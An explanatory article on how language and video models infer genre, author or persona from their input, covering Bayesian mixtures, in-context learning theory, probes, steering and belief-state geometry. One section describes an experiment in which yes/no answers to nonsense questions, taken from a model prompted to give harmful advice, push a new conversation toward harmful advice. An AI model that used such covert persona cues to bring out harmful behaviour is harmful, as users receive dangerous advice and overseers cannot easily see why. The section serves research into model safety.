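# How large generative models infer context such as perspective and genre from their input

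## What context means here and why models have to infer it

Generative models learn from large collections of text, images or video and then produce new material of the same kind. A language model continues text, and a video model generates further frames from an image or short clip. Most of the training material has no label for its author, genre or viewpoint, but the right continuation depends on all three.

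The sentence "The man came out of number 14 shortly after six, carrying a blue bag" could come from a novel, a police report or a diary. The novel might continue with "He had told nobody he was leaving", the police report with "Officers stopped him on Mill Road at 18:12", and the diary with "I watched from the kitchen and didn't wave." The sentence alone doesn't show which of these it comes from. Images can be ambiguous in the same way. A wet street at night, seen from about the height of a car bonnet, could be a film still, a frame from a dashcam or a screen from a driving game. A second later, the film may cut to a face, while the dashcam footage continues down the street without a cut and the view in the game turns whenever the player steers.

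Context here means the circumstances that produced an input, such as its genre, its author, its narrator or the camera's viewpoint. The prompt is the input itself. A cue is any feature of the prompt that is more likely under one context than under another. For example, a time written as "18:12" appears more often in police reports than in diaries. Much of the literature uses "context" to mean the input. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, a survey of more than 250 studies, use "prompt" and "context" interchangeably for the input text, and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, use "context" for the text a model receives before it starts generating. Distinguishing the two terms is useful because one prompt can fit several contexts, as in the blue bag example.

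The context a model infers need not be the real one. If someone who has never met a police officer types three lines in the style of a police report, a language model will still tend to continue the report. Its continuation depends on the context that would most plausibly have produced those lines, given the training data.

### Stated and inferred context

A prompt can state its context outright, as in "Write a news report about the fire." It can also begin like a news report, with a place name, a date and a clipped first sentence, in which case the model has to infer the context.

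Argyle and colleagues stated the context explicitly. They gave GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, short first-person backstories based on real participants' answers to US surveys, and had it list four words to describe supporters of a political party. The model described Democrats as liberal, socialist, communist and atheist after the backstory of a young, upper-class, strongly Republican white man, and as liberal, young, female and poor after that of an old, poor, strongly Democratic white woman.

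Stating a context and implying it are not sharply different, because a stated context is also a cue, usually a strong one. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) trained models on web pages preceded by the address of the source site, then added addresses to test questions. One model scored 54.7% on a set of everyday-knowledge questions with no address, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. An invented address, www.factquizmaster.com, also improved performance on common-knowledge tasks. No such site existed, so the effect must have come from what the words in the address suggest about a site.

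### How the models generate text and video

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. In an example from Chang and Bergen, "This is preposterous!" becomes six tokens, three of them for "preposterous". For every token in a fixed vocabulary, the model computes the probability that it comes next, given all the tokens so far:

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In an example from Argyle and colleagues, "home" might get a high probability after "Can you come" and "bananas" a low one. If "come" is changed to "eat", the order reverses. The program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the model's output becomes part of its next input. If the first generated words suggest a police report, they are cues for everything after them.

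Training compares the model's predictions with the actual next token at each point in existing text. The penalty for each token, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to it. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the average loss.

Many video generators are diffusion models and start from noise. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes two processes. The forward process spoils a training example gradually, each step shrinking the signal a little and adding a little random noise:

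xₜ = √(1 − βₜ) · xₜ₋₁ + √βₜ · ε

Here xₜ is the example after t steps, ε is fresh Gaussian noise and βₜ sets how much noise is added at step t. After enough steps, no trace of the original remains. A neural network learns the reverse process, which removes noise bit by bit. To generate a new clip, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes this generation as moving from coarse structure to fine detail. When the clip must continue a given image, that image guides each step.

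Context matters for denoising video much as it does for predicting the next word. A very noisy clip could have come from many different clean ones. A bright patch growing in the middle of the frame may come from an oncoming headlight if the camera is on a dashboard, or from a slow zoom if the clip is from a film, and the network's best estimate of the clean frames differs between the two cases.

### Why unlabelled data rewards working out the source

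Gao and colleagues point out that web pages about Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, range from memes ("Tim doesn't cook anymore") to biographies, and that ordinary training presents them all alike. Suppose half of the pages are memes and half are biographies, and that at a certain point every meme has one word and every biography has another. A model that ignores the type of page can do no better than give each word a probability of one half, for a loss of one bit. A model that infers the type from earlier words can predict the correct word with certainty, for a loss of zero. Training lowers the loss, so it favours internal computations that distinguish memes from biographies, even though the pages aren't labelled.

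*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) illustrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Each article has a single author and no byline. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but an article by an A-type author contains only propositions from the A set. A model therefore has to infer the author's type from an article's earlier propositions to predict the later ones well.

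Theoretical work can use a more general picture, the hidden Markov model, which is a process that moves between unseen states and emits a visible symbol at each step. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) treats training text as a mixture of such processes. Each document has one hidden "concept", which sets the probability of each move between states. In a short encyclopedia biography, for instance, a name tends to be followed by a nationality and then an occupation. To predict these documents accurately, a model must infer the concept from the text so far, and Bayes' rule is the ideal way to do this.

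If models infer context because labels are missing, supplying labels should weaken that inference. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues found such an effect with artificial data in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025). They generated strings of symbols from 32 grammars, which differed in five two-way choices of rules, and trained small language models on them. One model never received labels, while others received labels for one, three or all five choices on half of their training strings. When labels were present at test time, the models trained with them predicted the next symbol much better, so information about a string's grammar is useful for prediction.

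When tested without labels, all the models had the same average loss, but they completed short prompts differently. The table gives the share of strings that each model completed grammatically.

| Labels in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols given | 25 symbols given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

The model that never received a label could do the task with five symbols. The models with three or five labels needed more of the string, and then did as well or slightly better. Real text is much messier than these grammars, but the experiment isolates the effect of labels, which would not be possible with web data.

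Labelling web text with its source mostly makes training more efficient. Gao and colleagues added site addresses to the training text and matched a standard model's average test results with a third less data. They left the addresses out for the last tenth of training so that the model would also work without them. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), addresses let a model trained on 60 billion tokens match one trained on 100 billion, but labels for quality, topic or format did not noticeably speed up training. Perhaps topic and format are already obvious from the first few lines, while an address adds information that the page does not contain. This explanation is tentative, because Gao and colleagues also found machine-generated topic labels usable.

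A base model has only learned to predict data. Given "Write a news report about the fire", it may write the report, or it may treat the request as part of a school worksheet and write the next exercise. In post-training, developers then adjust the model on dialogues until its replies suit them. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that post-training mainly refines one persona, the helpful assistant, out of the many characters that a model has learned to imitate. They are unsure how complete this account is. They also note that base models can already act as rudimentary assistants if the prompt is laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. In that case, the model infers the assistant's role from the layout.

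### Activations, probes and steering

Outputs alone do not show how a model arrived at them, so many researchers also examine its internal state. Most current language models are transformers, networks that process the prompt in a stack of layers, often several dozen. The numbers that the network computes on the way are its activations. At each token position a running vector, the residual stream, passes up through the stack, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified:

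h(layer ℓ) = h(layer ℓ − 1) + attention output + feed-forward output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part transforms the information at the current position. The vector at the last token of a prompt can therefore hold information about the whole text before it, including its likely genre or author.

A linear probe tests whether a model's activations encode the context. Researchers run the model on many prompts whose context they know, record the activations, and fit a simple classifier that predicts the context from a weighted sum of them. They then test the classifier on prompts that weren't used to fit it. Higuchi and colleagues probed their models for the grammar behind each string. After five symbols, the probes' accuracy was near chance for the models trained with three or five labels and clearly better for the model trained without labels,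 which is consistent with the models' completions.

A high score can mislead because the probe itself may have learned the task. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The real task was to identify parts of speech. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, while a probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe was much better at memorising, so its nearly identical score on the real task reveals much less about the model. Probes for genre raise a similar worry, since they will also score well if they have merely learned that "officer" and "suspect" go with police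 reports.

Steering changes the activations while the model runs. In a common version, researchers average the activations over prompts from each of two contexts, such as police reports and novels, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction v. They then add a multiple of v to the activation h at some layer, giving h + αv, and look at the output. If the model then reliably continues the blue-bag sentence as a police report, the direction influences genre. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction found on one set of prompts may fail on another, and that the added vector may alter several properties at once or work through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

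### Three questions about inferred context

These methods address separate questions: whether the context can be read from the model's activations, whether the output fits the context, and whether the context encoded in the activations causes the output to fit.

For the toy encyclopedia, the answer to each question is yes. Andreas trained a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, on 10,000 unsigned articles of ten propositions each. A linear probe on the activations at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles 98% of the time. Of the articles the network generated, 31% were consistent with an A-type author and 33% with a B-type author. If the network had drawn each article's ten propositions at random from two equally large sets with no overlap, only about one article in 500 would have stayed within a single set.

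A property can also be present in a model's activations but have little or no influence on what the model writes. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) gave German texts to six base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Linear probes on the activations separated the two classes well. The models' answers did not, and often ranked human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts. On average, post-training made the answers worse. Probes could also read the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model. Several base models still answered poorly about these statements, but in this case post-training fixed their answers.

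Even when the probe and the output agree, the signal the probe finds may not have caused the output. A model might continue a police report correctly by picking up the time format and the clipped sentences directly, without using the "police report" signal. Testing this requires an intervention. Andreas set the network's starting state to the average state from A-type articles and had it generate text. It produced A-type propositions in 89% of samples and O-type propositions in the rest.

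## How cues in a prompt change the probabilities of different contexts

A prompt rarely settles its context completely. The best prediction of the next token then combines the predictions that would be right under each possible context, with more weight on the more probable ones. If the training text comes from a set of contexts c, this prediction is

P(token | prompt) = Σ P(token | prompt, c) · P(c | prompt), summed over all contexts c

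P(token | prompt, c) is the probability that the token comes next if c is the true context. P(c | prompt) is the posterior of c, its probability in light of the cues in the prompt. Before any cues, each context has a prior probability P(c), which reflects how common it is in the training text. Bayes' rule turns priors into posteriors:

P(c | prompt) = P(prompt | c) · P(c) / P(prompt)

The likelihood, P(prompt | c), is the probability that context c would produce exactly this prompt. P(prompt) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all contexts, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

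### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of a model's training documents are news reports, 30% are novels and 10% are recipes, and that a prompt begins "The kitchen was quiet until Anna". The likelihoods below are invented.

| Context | Prior | Likelihood of the opening words | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News report | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.16 |
| Novel | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.82 |
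| Recipe | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

News reports are twice as common as novels, but the opening words are ten times as likely in a novel, so a novel ends up five times as probable as a news report. Real sentences have far smaller probabilities than these in every genre, but dividing all three likelihoods by a million would leave the posteriors unchanged.

Now suppose that "whispered" follows this opening with probability 0.02 in novels, 0.001 in news reports and 0.0001 in recipes. The mixture formula gives

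P("whispered" | prompt) ≈ 0.02 × 0.82 + 0.001 × 0.16 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.017

Using the prior weights instead of the posteriors would give only 0.007. If the program picks "whispered", which is 20 times as likely in a novel as in a news report, the posterior probability of the novel rises from 0.82 to 0.99.

Comparing two contexts at a time makes the arithmetic simpler. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule turns multiplication into addition:

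log [P(novel | prompt) / P(news | prompt)] = log [P(novel) / P(news)] + log [P(prompt | novel) / P(prompt | news)]

In bits, the log odds of a novel over news start at −1 because novels are half as common. The opening words add 3.32 bits, for a total of 2.32, or odds of five to one. "Whispered" adds 4.32 bits and brings the odds to a hundred to one.

The bits of evidence from different cues can be added together if the cues are independent within each context. The 3.32 bits might consist of 2.32 for a character with no surname, if that is five times as likely in a novel, and 1 for the domestic setting, if that is twice as likely. Quotation marks and "she said" usually occur together, so adding both at full strength would count much of the same evidence twice. A predictor that reads from left to right can avoid this problem by comparing how likely each token is in each context, given all the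 earlier tokens. The logarithms of those ratios always add up to the exact total.

### In-context learning as inference about a hidden concept

Xie and colleagues were among the first to apply this reasoning to large language models. They wanted to explain in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt while the model's parameters stay fixed. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". On their account, the training data included short biographies, and the two examples raise the posterior probability of the concept behind those biographies until it dominates the mixture, rather than teaching the model a new skill.

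Such prompts look odd by the standards of the training text. Instead of going on to an occupation, as a biography would, the prompt jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". These jumps have a low probability in ordinary documents and could mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the inference can survive them. They compared each wrong concept θ with the concept θ* that the examples share, using the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

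r(θ) = (1/n) · log [P(prompt | θ) / P(prompt | θ*)]

After n examples, the weight of the wrong concept relative to the right one is its prior odds times exp(n · r). This weight shrinks exponentially if r stays below zero, which happens when the information about the concept in each example's tokens outweighs the distortion from the jumps between examples. Longer examples help because each contains more informative tokens but adds only one jump. The inputs provide evidence as well as the outputs, so both the names and the nationalities in the prompt support the biography concept.

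The proof makes the strong assumptions that a mixture of hidden Markov models produced the training text, that the language model learned this mixture perfectly, and that the concept behind the prompt occurred in training. It also assumes that the marker between examples, such as a line break, is not strong evidence for a wrong concept. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), a philosophical paper on causal learning, rightly notes that the result is not a theorem about arbitrary prompts in natural language.

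Xie and colleagues built an artificial dataset called GINC to test whether real networks behave as the theory predicts. Five hidden Markov models, one per concept, generated 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens. The test prompts contained up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples for both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The table gives the accuracy for three vocabulary sizes, with 64 examples of 10 tokens each.

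| Model | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60% | 67% | 93% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81% | 85% | 98% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 85% | 89% | 98% |
| LSTM | 96% | 96% | 99% |

In-context learning failed when the training documents came from a single concept, when they contained every possible transition between tokens but in random order, and when the prompts came from five new concepts. The models had therefore learned to choose among concepts they knew, as the theory describes, and could not work out unfamiliar ones.

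Other results fit the theory less well. With the smallest vocabulary, the LSTM had a slightly higher loss on ordinary documents than the 16-layer transformer (1.35 against 1.33) but was much more accurate on the prompts. Two models can therefore predict ordinary text about equally well but differ in accuracy on unusual prompts. The order of the examples also affected accuracy, which varied by 10 to 40 percentage points when Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of the same four examples with a small transformer.

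### Measuring ambiguity

More recent theory keeps the hidden context but drops the assumption of perfect learning. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, define the ambiguity of a prompt as the probability that its likeliest context is not the true one:

ambiguity = 1 − the largest P(c | prompt)

In the worked example, ambiguity is 0.4 before the first word, 0.18 after the opening words and 0.01 after "whispered". Jiao and colleagues prove that, on average, further text from the same source lowers ambiguity or leaves it unchanged, but a particular continuation can raise it. If the next phrase after "Anna" were five times as likely in a news report as in a novel, the two genres would become about equally likely and ambiguity would rise from 0.18 to about 0.5.

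The prompt "Albert Einstein was" could continue with "German", "a physicist" or "wise". Putting "Nikola Tesla was inventor; Isaac Newton was mathematician; Marie Curie was chemist" in front of it makes an occupation much more likely. The prior probability of each task also matters. If one task is a thousand times rarer than another in the training text, the examples must provide about ten bits of evidence for the rarer task to make the two equally likely. Jiao and colleagues limit this disadvantage by assuming that no task is more than a fixed number of times as common as any other.

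They also prove that a trained model's answer can differ from the right answer for the most likely context by at most the error left over from training plus the ambiguity of the prompt. This bound is useless as a numerical guarantee for real models, because the training term grows with the size of the vocabulary raised to a power larger than the maximum document length. The ambiguity term is more instructive, because it implies that even a perfectly trained model may miss what a user wants if the prompt leaves several tasks open.

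The contexts in these models form a list, from which each document gets one. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, instead describe context as a function that varies from document to document. Each possible next word w gets a score with two parts:

score(w) = g(recent words) · φ₁(w) + h(recent words) · φ₂(w)

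The probability of w is proportional to the exponential of its score. The functions φ₁ and φ₂ turn words into lists of numbers. The function g is the same for all documents and covers general language. For example, it makes "nice" or "bad" more likely than "cat" after "Yesterday, the weather was". The function h is specific to one document. In a story about friends meeting in a bar, it makes "beer" more likely than "three course menu" after "ordered a". A model can learn g from the whole training collection, but it has to estimate h from the current document.

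Kong and colleagues use this model to bound the prediction error of transformers, not to generate realistic text. In real language, most words are nearly impossible at any given point, and the model can't reproduce this. Still, it shows that inference about context doesn't require a fixed list of genres.

### Gradual and sudden changes

The mixture formula averages over contexts. A model could also pick the single most probable context and ignore the rest:

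P(token | prompt) = P(token | prompt, c*), where c* is the context with the largest posterior

Statisticians call the two methods model averaging and model selection. Under model selection, the output changes abruptly when one context becomes more probable than another. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues looked for such changes in GPT-3.5 and related OpenAI models by giving them sequences of coin flips (*In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, 2023).

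In one task, GPT-3.5 judged whether a repeating sequence of coin flips, such as heads, tails, heads, tails, came from a random process or a non-random algorithm. It gave short sequences a high probability of being random, but as the sequences got longer, that probability dropped sharply to a low value. In another task, the model continued a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails. Bigelow and colleagues added up the probability it gave to the 3 valid continuations among the 64 possible sequences of six flips. With little input, the model produced random-looking flips. After more repetitions, it shifted to continuing the pattern, and its accuracy followed an S-shaped curve as the input got longer.

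The curves that Bigelow and colleagues take as evidence for selection over averaging are suggestive, but averaging can produce an S-shape too. A fair coin gives any particular sequence of n flips a probability of 1/2ⁿ, while a rule that fixes every flip gives its own sequence a probability of 1. Each flip that fits the rule therefore adds one bit of evidence for it, doubling its odds. If the rule starts with odds of 1 to 1,024, its posterior probability is 0.11 after seven flips, 0.50 after ten and 0.89 after thirteen. The evidence grows steadily, but most of the change in probability happens within a few flips. Distinguishing selection from averaging would require showing that the switch is sharper than this calculation allows, which depends on priors that nobody can observe directly.

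In everyday use, both methods mean that evidence for a new context can build up in a prompt with little visible effect until a few more words change the output a great deal.

### Personas carried by yes/no answers

A cue can indicate a context without having any sensible connection to it. Feng and Radmard (2025), in *I Am Large, I Contain Multitudes*, found that yes/no answers to nonsense questions can carry information about a persona. The experiments used Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.1 8B, and Radmard (2025) describes them in more detail.

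The researchers began with pairs of instructions, one for a well-behaved assistant and one for an assistant that gave harmful advice in one area, such as medicine, finance or sport. After the model had answered some safety-related questions in one of these roles, they asked it questions like "Would teaspoons whistle symphonies when magnets learn origami?" and recorded the relative probability of "Yes" and "No". The probabilities differed between the personas, so for each area the researchers kept the questions with the largest differences and paired each with the answer that one persona favoured more than the other did.

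They then started a new conversation that contained only these questions and answers, without the original instructions or advice. To see which persona the model now favoured, they measured the probability it gave to safe and harmful answers written in advance. The baseline was the same questions in the same order with random answers. In most cases, answers taken from the harmful persona made harmful advice more probable. For the Mistral model, the effect appeared in every area and also spread from one area to another. Llama's results were less consistent. Its financial advice barely changed, and only answers collected after medical advice affected all areas. Radmard reports the direction of these effects but not their size.

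Because only the answers differed between conversations, the wording of the questions can't explain the effect. Small differences in how likely each persona is to give an answer can add up to a large one. Suppose that one persona says "Yes" to a nonsense question 55% of the time and the other 45% of the time. A "Yes" then adds 0.29 bits of evidence for the first persona. Twenty answers chosen to point the same way would add 5.8 bits, enough to turn even odds into odds of about 55 to 1. Twenty answers sampled naturally from that persona would add only about 0.6 bits on average, since many would point the wrong way. The experimenters' selection of questions and answers therefore makes the signal much stronger than it would be in an ordinary conversation.

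When the researchers removed the persona instructions before collecting the yes/no answers, but left the harmful advice in place, the effect in the Mistral model reversed. This result does not fit the idea that a persona simply passes from one conversation to another. Radmard suggests that, because the prompt no longer gave a reason for the dangerous advice, the model may have moved into a "defensive" persona and encoded that one instead. The researchers did not test this explanation.

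### Do language models pass Bayesian tests?

All these accounts treat Bayes' rule as at least a rough description of what language models do. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test this strictly, using the fact that a Bayesian reasoner cannot expect new evidence to move their beliefs in a known direction.

In the worked example, the posterior probability of the novel is 0.822 after "The kitchen was quiet until Anna". "Whispered" would raise it to 0.990, and the other possible words would lower it to 0.819 on average. The average of these two values, weighted by the probabilities of the two outcomes (0.017 and 0.983), is again 0.822. The posterior is a martingale, meaning that its expected future value always equals its current value.

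When the order of the items carries no information, as with flips of one coin, a Bayesian model's predictions must have this property too:

P(item n+1 = z | first n items) = P(item n+k = z | first n items), for every k

Suppose a language model has seen 50 flips of a coin and gives heads a probability of 0.7. If it generates the next 25 flips itself, the probability it gives heads on the flip after that should still average 0.7 over many runs, because its own output contains no new information about the coin. Falck and colleagues call it an "introspective hallucination" when the model's own output shifts this average.

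The tests covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, for some tasks, GPT-4. In the coin task, the models were given 50 outcomes and mostly passed when they generated 25 more, although GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more frequent when the models generated 100 outcomes. In a task with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed at the settings shown, and GPT-3.5 deviated at other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on a list of imaginary patients with a symptom and a disease. Uncertainty should shrink at a known rate as data accumulate, but a separate check found that it shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5.

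Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Their evidence is decisive against exact Bayesian inference on such data, but weaker against approximate inference because, as they point out, small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of going astray at each step has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Their tasks are also very different from ordinary text, where order usually matters. For example, shuffling a novel's sentences changes the evidence they provide.

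#### Coin flips with a short memory

Coin flips also allow a model's prediction to be compared directly with the correct one. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) found that every model tested started with a bias towards heads. Telling base models that a coin was unfair made little difference, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80%, so a stated context is not always a strong cue. Examples worked better, with three sample flips noticeably improving the predictions, although even 100 did not remove the error completely.

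Gupta and colleagues then switched coins halfway through. The first 50 flips came up heads 75% of the time, and the next 50 only 25%. Ordinary Bayesian updating for a single coin keeps a count for heads, α, and a count for tails, β, and predicts heads with probability α / (α + β). The language models adapted faster than this after the switch. A modified rule fitted them better, in which both counts shrink by a factor γ before each new flip adds 1 to one of them:

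α ← γα + 1 if heads, or γα if tails; β ← γβ + 1 if tails, or γβ if heads

With γ = 0.9, for example, a flip from 20 steps ago would count only about an eighth as much as the latest one. A model that updates like this will fail a test that assumes a single unchanging coin, because its predictions depend on the order of the flips. But the rule makes sense if the coin might change, and documents do change topic, speaker and scene. Some of the apparent failure of Bayesian updating may therefore come from assuming that the source can change.

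Discounting does not explain every error. In *BayesBench* (2026), language models saw 100 flips, one per turn, and predicted the next one each time. The correct answer, if all biases are equally likely beforehand, is

P(heads) = (1 + number of heads) / (2 + number of flips)

After 75 heads in 100 flips, the ideal predicted probability of heads on the next flip is 0.745. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, and those of larger models differed more clearly between coins. Smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to 0.5, while larger models' predictions were often too close to 0 or 1.

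#### The cost of the errors

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply directly to Falck and colleagues. They accept that language models fail the exact test, and ask how much worse the failures make the predictions. If b is the Bayesian prediction and q is the model's, the expected extra loss for the next symbol is

extra loss = Σ b(y) · log [b(y) / q(y)], summed over the possible symbols y

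The extra loss is zero when the two predictions agree. In one test, Qwen2.5 models read 256 random symbols and predicted the next one, and a uniform guess was mixed into their predictions with a weight of 1%. With two possible symbols, the extra loss on the next symbol was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter model. With four possible symbols, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These errors are small compared with the one-bit loss from predicting a fair coin flip.

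A long sequence is an easy test because copying the observed frequencies gives almost the same answer as Bayesian inference. The two differ more when data are scarce. After four examples with four possible symbols, the 7-billion-parameter model was closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies by 0.76 bits. Raw frequencies give zero probability to a symbol that hasn't appeared yet, but the model gave such symbols some probability.

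Chlon and colleagues also traced the order sensitivity to positional encoding, which represents each token's position in a transformer's input. Small transformers trained without it gave the same predictions for every order of the flips, to within rounding error. With any of four common encodings, the order slightly affected the predictions. In Qwen2.5-7B, restarting the position numbers in each example cut the variation between orders about 21-fold but made predictions slightly worse. When the task depended on order, the same change severely hurt performance. Language models need positional information to process word order, and sensitivity to the order of coin flips seems to be a side effect of providing it.

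Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test to multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question many times in a row, with its earlier answers still in the prompt. The average probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Placing five independently sampled answers in the prompt beforehand removed most of the drift. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for a martingale. It also does not mean the answers are correct.

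Models do worse when they have to calculate probabilities explicitly. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) gave models a set of hypotheses, their priors and some evidence, and asked for a posterior. Without written reasoning, the models' answers were inaccurate even when there was a simple exact answer. Reasoning greatly reduced the error in all three models tested with it, and Gemma-4-31B made mostly consistent updates for up to ten experiments. However, stating a posterior is a different task from continuing a text in the right genre, and a model may do the latter well without being able to report the probabilities that would justify it.

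### Behaving as if and computing

Together, these tests support only the claim that, in many simple settings, language models predict roughly as if they were updating probabilities by Bayes' rule, but with distorted priors, a bias towards recent evidence and some sensitivity to order. Gupta and colleagues explicitly make no stronger claim. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* likewise concludes that trained networks can approximate Bayesian predictions in controlled tasks.

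The mixture formula describes the ideal output for text from mixed sources, but a network could come close to that output without computing a posterior, meaning without any internal quantity that corresponds to P(c | prompt). The coin formula is an example. It is the exact Bayesian answer, averaged over every possible bias of the coin, but a program can get it by counting heads, adding one and dividing. Chlon and colleagues compared their models with an add-one rule of this kind and found that the models were about as close to it as to their Bayesian reference, which starts from a slightly different prior.

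In Qwen2.5-7B, a linear probe could read the number of symbols seen and the number of ones almost perfectly from the residual stream. To test whether the model used these counts, the researchers copied a small part of the activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another prompt with different counts. At layer 24, this restored 88% of the difference between the two outputs, while copying a random part of the same size restored none of it. So the model uses the counts, which for a coin contain everything that Bayesian inference requires. No such simple tally exists for a genre or an author, so the evidence there has to come from belief states, the probabilities over possible sources that the network's activations may encode.

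## How a transformer represents its uncertainty about the source of its input

A belief state can be very small. Suppose that a series of coin flips comes from one of two coins, a biased one that lands heads 80% of the time and a fair one, and that both are equally likely at the start. Four heads in a row have a probability of 0.8⁴ = 0.4096 with the biased coin and 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 with the fair one. The probability of the biased coin therefore rises from 0.5 to

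0.4096 / (0.4096 + 0.0625) ≈ 0.87

By the mixture formula, the next flip lands heads with probability 0.87 × 0.8 + 0.13 × 0.5 ≈ 0.76.

A predictor can now forget the flips and keep only the number 0.87. If p is the current probability of the biased coin, the next flip changes it as follows:

after heads: p ← 0.8p / (0.8p + 0.5(1 − p))

after tails: p ← 0.2p / (0.2p + 0.5(1 − p))

Another heads would raise p to 0.91, and tails would lower it to 0.72. Neither formula uses the earlier flips. Six heads and one tail, in any order, also give a p of 0.87, so the predictions from then on are practically the same as after four heads. A tally of heads and tails would also work, but it requires two numbers instead of one.

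### Fixed sources and changing states

The coin in this example never changes. If someone instead swaps the coins with probability 0.1 after each flip, older flips provide less evidence about which coin is in use. After four heads, the probability that the next flip uses the biased coin is then 0.73 rather than 0.87, and it never exceeds 0.78, however many heads follow.

With swaps, the flips come from a small hidden Markov model whose hidden state is the current coin. For any hidden Markov model with known probabilities, the belief state after a new symbol x is

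new b(j) = Σ b(i) · P(x, j | i) / P(x), summed over all states i

Here b(i) is the previous probability of state i, P(x, j | i) is the probability that the process, starting from state i, emits symbol x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the total probability of x.

The same rule covers a fixed source, which is a state that the process never leaves. Most documents involve both fixed and changing sources. A novel's scenes and speakers change but its author does not, so evidence about the author stays useful for much longer.

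*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) derives how quickly a model's loss should fall over a document as the model works out the source and the source's current state. With the two fixed coins, an ideal predictor's average loss is 0.93 bits on the first flip and approaches 0.86 bits as it becomes clear which coin is being flipped. With a single known coin, the loss stays flat because there is nothing to work out. Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on several artificial processes and found that the loss at each position converged to the predicted curve. These curves describe only the network's output, so they do not test whether it stores a belief.

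### A triangle of beliefs

A belief about three states consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Any two of them determine the third, so every belief can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. Moving a point straight toward a corner makes that corner's state more probable.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used this picture to predict what the activations of a trained transformer should look like. Their data came from Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and the letters A, B and C. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. The state it is then in emits its own letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other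 two with probability 0.075. The update rule gives these beliefs:

| Letters so far | A-state | B-state | C-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, A | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A, B | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| B, A | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Unlike with the fixed coins, the order matters, because the latest letter says most about the current state.

Each letter maps the whole triangle of possible beliefs onto a smaller triangle that extends toward that letter's corner. Each further letter shrinks these triangles again, producing a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The theory therefore predicts an exact position in the triangle for each of the 59,049 possible sequences of ten letters.

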